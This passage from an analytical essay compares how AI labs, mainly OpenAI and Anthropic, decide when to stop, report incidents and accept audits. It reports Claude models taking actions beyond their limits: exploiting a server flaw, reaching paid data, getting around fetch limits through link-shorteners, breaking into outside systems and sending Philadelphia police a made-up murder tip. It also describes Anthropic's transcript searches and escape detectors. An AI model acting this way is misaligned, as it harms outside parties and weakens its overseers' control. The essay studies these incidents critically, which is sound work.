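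OpenAI's record is better in other respects. It repeatedly stopped valuable work even though it had no evidence of large-scale harm, whereas NASA flew the shuttle 24 times with a faulty joint. OpenAI's limited trial among staff found faults that its tests had missed. Nobody is known to have died in the incidents of 2026, and the failures became public early enough for other companies to learn from them. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI had more such incidents than its competitors or was better at finding them.

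OpenAI's most promising change was to start staging earlier, during training. In August it held back its largest run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, much like a staged release that increases computing power instead of the number of users. A lab can do the same with tools and permissions, giving a new model very few at first and adding more as it passes each test. But as the long-running model showed, some behaviour may appear only above a certain level of ability, so a small run can go perfectly and still provide little evidence about the large one. The containment around the large run therefore has to be strong enough for a model that behaves worse than any of the smaller ones did.

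## Anthropic's release rules, incident reports and slower training

Anthropic tried to decide in advance what would make it stop work, whereas OpenAI mostly stopped after something had gone wrong. Anthropic published its rule in 2023 and loosened it in February 2026. In November 2026 it announced that it had reached one of the rule's most important thresholds, and then that it had delayed its next large training run.

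### A rule for stopping, written in advance

Anthropic (2026) describes the original version of this rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

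An error budget also stops releases by prior agreement, so nobody has to win an argument for stopping on the day of a deadline. But it measures failures that have already happened, while Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model could do. A threshold can therefore stop work before the first failure, which is essential if that failure might be irreversible. The drawback is that people have to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. Testers may disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon, whereas anyone can count the minutes a website was down.

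Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company activated them in May 2025 as part of its third level of safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version.

Anthropic also revised the policy often, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records.

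| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First if-then commitments |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Up to six months between full assessments, instead of three; fewer fixed tests |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with most stopping commitments now dependent on competitors |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

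Some of the 2024 changes followed lapses. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and others could not establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, then lengthened the interval between evaluations and relaxed the margin. It had a sensible reason to lengthen the interval, because the three-month deadline had led to rushed tests. But NASA also relaxed its limit for O-ring damage in steps that seemed sensible at the time. Anthropic did at least publish both the lapses and the changes, so outsiders can see how its requirements have changed.

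The timing of the 2025 change is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it first had to meet it. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

### Why Anthropic loosened the commitment

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the February 2026 rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards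 needed at later levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

These reasons rested on the argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models.

The current policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead. The second is when every competitor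 with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must at least match.

Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic could still pause in that case, and says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but a team that had used up its error budget would have to pause.

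The case against the rewrite is that a stopping rule matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping, and Anthropic gave up the unconditional version before it reached the levels where stopping would hurt it most. The argument about competition also has no obvious limit, because each company can point to a less careful rival, and all of them can then continue at a level of risk that none would accept alone.

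Anthropic's best defence is that a promise it expected to break would have been worth little and might have persuaded governments that the problem was under control. The new policy also makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse in private. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report.

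Barkett and colleagues suggested checking whether AI companies revise their safety policies after new findings or in response to competitors. Anthropic's rewrite fits both descriptions, so this check doesn't settle whether the company was learning or drifting. The policy now works mainly as a system of plans and public reports, and as a rule for stopping only in limited circumstances.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

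One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation probably a large part of the cause and further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold improvement, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold one.

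On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about that model alone.

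It makes sense to act on expectations because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that the company's own figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

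Nobody can measure AI progress as precisely as a web team can measure its error budget. A team that has used 98.5% of its budget knows exactly how many minutes it has left, but a rule for AI progress that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2 relies heavily on the judgement of whoever applies it.

Reaching the threshold doesn't automatically stop work. Under the policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and central logs of all critical AI development. AI systems will search these logs for threats from employees or from other AI systems. Anthropic must also publish its progress in risk reports, with outside review. These measures are useful, but a company could carry them all out without slowing down. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications".

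### A false tip about a murder

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which sorted the behaviour into four categories, with examples. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. The categories do not show how many cases there were. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

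The best-known case began on July 18, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Claude wrote in its tip that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave none.

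The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them in October, 81 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to tell them, though 81 days is nearly three months. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

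By then Anthropic had already been searching for incidents, and in July it had disclosed three cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January.

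Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but it may still have missed some. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about 5% of the time, so finding all four rules out little more than a search that misses over half of such incidents. Anthropic's engineers also knew about these four incidents when they designed the search.

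In August, Anthropic had added a detector that blocks a model's action if it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This was a good response to the break-ins, in which a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. But the Philadelphia model didn't need to escape, because its task was to use live websites. Knight Capital's repairs after its 2011 loss were too narrow in the same way.

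After the October report, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This is better than a pause with a fixed end date because the company has to show that the monitoring works before it restores access. The drawback is that tests on copies of websites may miss problems that only appear on real ones.

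### What pilots can report in confidence

Aviation has a much older system for learning from incidents like these. In December 1974, an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

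The FAA responded with a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports, and the scheme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report to it. NASA removes their names, and analysts with aviation experience look for hazards, warn the organisations that can correct them, and publish anonymous versions of the reports.

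The FAA will usually waive a fine or suspension if the person sent a report within ten days, although it can still record the violation. The waiver covers only unintentional violations by people who have committed no other violation in the previous five years. It excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show someone is unfit for the job.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
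| Who reports | People who made or saw the mistake | Staff who search transcripts; employees can also report breaches of policy anonymously |
| Protection | Limited waiver of FAA penalties | Company ban on retaliation |
| Who analyses | NASA | Anthropic, with some outside review |
| Who learns | The whole industry | Anyone who reads what Anthropic publishes |

An AI company has one large advantage over an airline, because its models leave transcripts that, like flight recorder data, exist whether or not anyone reports an incident. But a transcript can't show why an engineer thought a test was safe, or whether a colleague had objected. Companies still need people to report these things, and someone who fears for their job or their shares may prefer to report to a neutral body rather than an executive.

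A neutral body could also recognise sooner that several laboratories share a fault. One outside partner built all the evaluations in which Claude broke into real systems. If that partner had also supplied other laboratories, an analyst who saw everyone's reports could have warned them before they ran the same tests. Anthropic's public disclosures can provide some of this warning, but only after the company has found the problem and decided to publish it.

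The FAA's waiver protects individuals and was never meant to excuse an airline from telling the people it had harmed. An AI company could likewise keep its engineers' names confidential and still notify the police within days.

### What a six-week delay buys

On September 12, 2026, the heads of rival laboratories publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown, and that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei conceded that American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

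When Anthropic earlier suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted its sincerity, telling Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, accepted temporary slowdowns as a first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to install preventive controls.

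On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable.

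These measures put Anthropic at a disadvantage, since its American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead, and this weakens Giansiracusa's suspicion. But they may not delay dangerous AI by much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. Other research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can use improved methods when training starts.

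The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

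The forecasts estimate when dangerous AI will arrive, not how well prepared people will be. Suppose one company spends six weeks finding and fixing weaknesses in the computers that will hold its next model, while another waits six weeks and does nothing. The delays are equally long, but only the first makes theft less likely. The seven flights NASA required of the Falcon 9's frozen design also took time, but they provided evidence.

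Delay alone can still help if it gives governments time to pass laws or negotiate. Two or three days are far too short for that, so the value of Anthropic's pretraining delay depends almost entirely on what the company learns and repairs. Roger Dearnaley gives some reason for optimism in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, where he notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities research to alignment and safety.

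The 14-day wait could also provide evidence if staff spend it watching how the model behaves in other work. But Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip 81 days after the event. If staff took nearly that long to notice a similar problem in a new model, the wait would end more than two months too early. It would be much more useful if they could detect problems faster.

Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks safety will require many years of slowdown, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, weeks of slowdown will not be enough, even if they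 are used well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework in January 2027 on the pace of development.

### Auditors and legal duties

So far Anthropic has mostly judged for itself when to stop and what to disclose. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, is supposed to add outside checks. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

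The law already requires some incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will set a general limit of 72 hours when it takes effect in 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

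These laws would have done little about the false tip. California's definition of an incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that greatly increase catastrophic risk. The 15-day reporting deadline also starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company can search its records slowly without missing the deadline. Aviation's confidential reporting system mostly collects events that harmed nobody, and the AI laws leave out most events of that kind.

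*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes letting outsiders look for such events themselves. Independent auditors would examine whole companies, including their security, their decisions and the models they use internally. An audit limited to released products would have missed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The paper defines four levels of assurance and recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier developers. The second gives auditors more confidential information and makes them less dependent on the company's word, and the paper recommends that the leading companies reach it soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

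Because models change so often, Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when any of them no longer holds. OpenAI treated its own safety case in much the same way when an agent got online in September. This rule would stop a company from relying on an old audit as the Nimrod's assessors relied on the aircraft's service record.

Auditors who depend on a company for income may be reluctant to criticise it. The proposal would make auditors disclose financial ties, limit staff moves between auditing firms and AI companies, and create a body to audit the auditors. Several of its authors have an interest in the idea because they work for organisations that could be paid to do such audits, including METR and Transluce. Anthropic's experience still gives the proposal some support, because the company found its fourth break-in, which its own search had missed,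 while preparing records for METR to examine.
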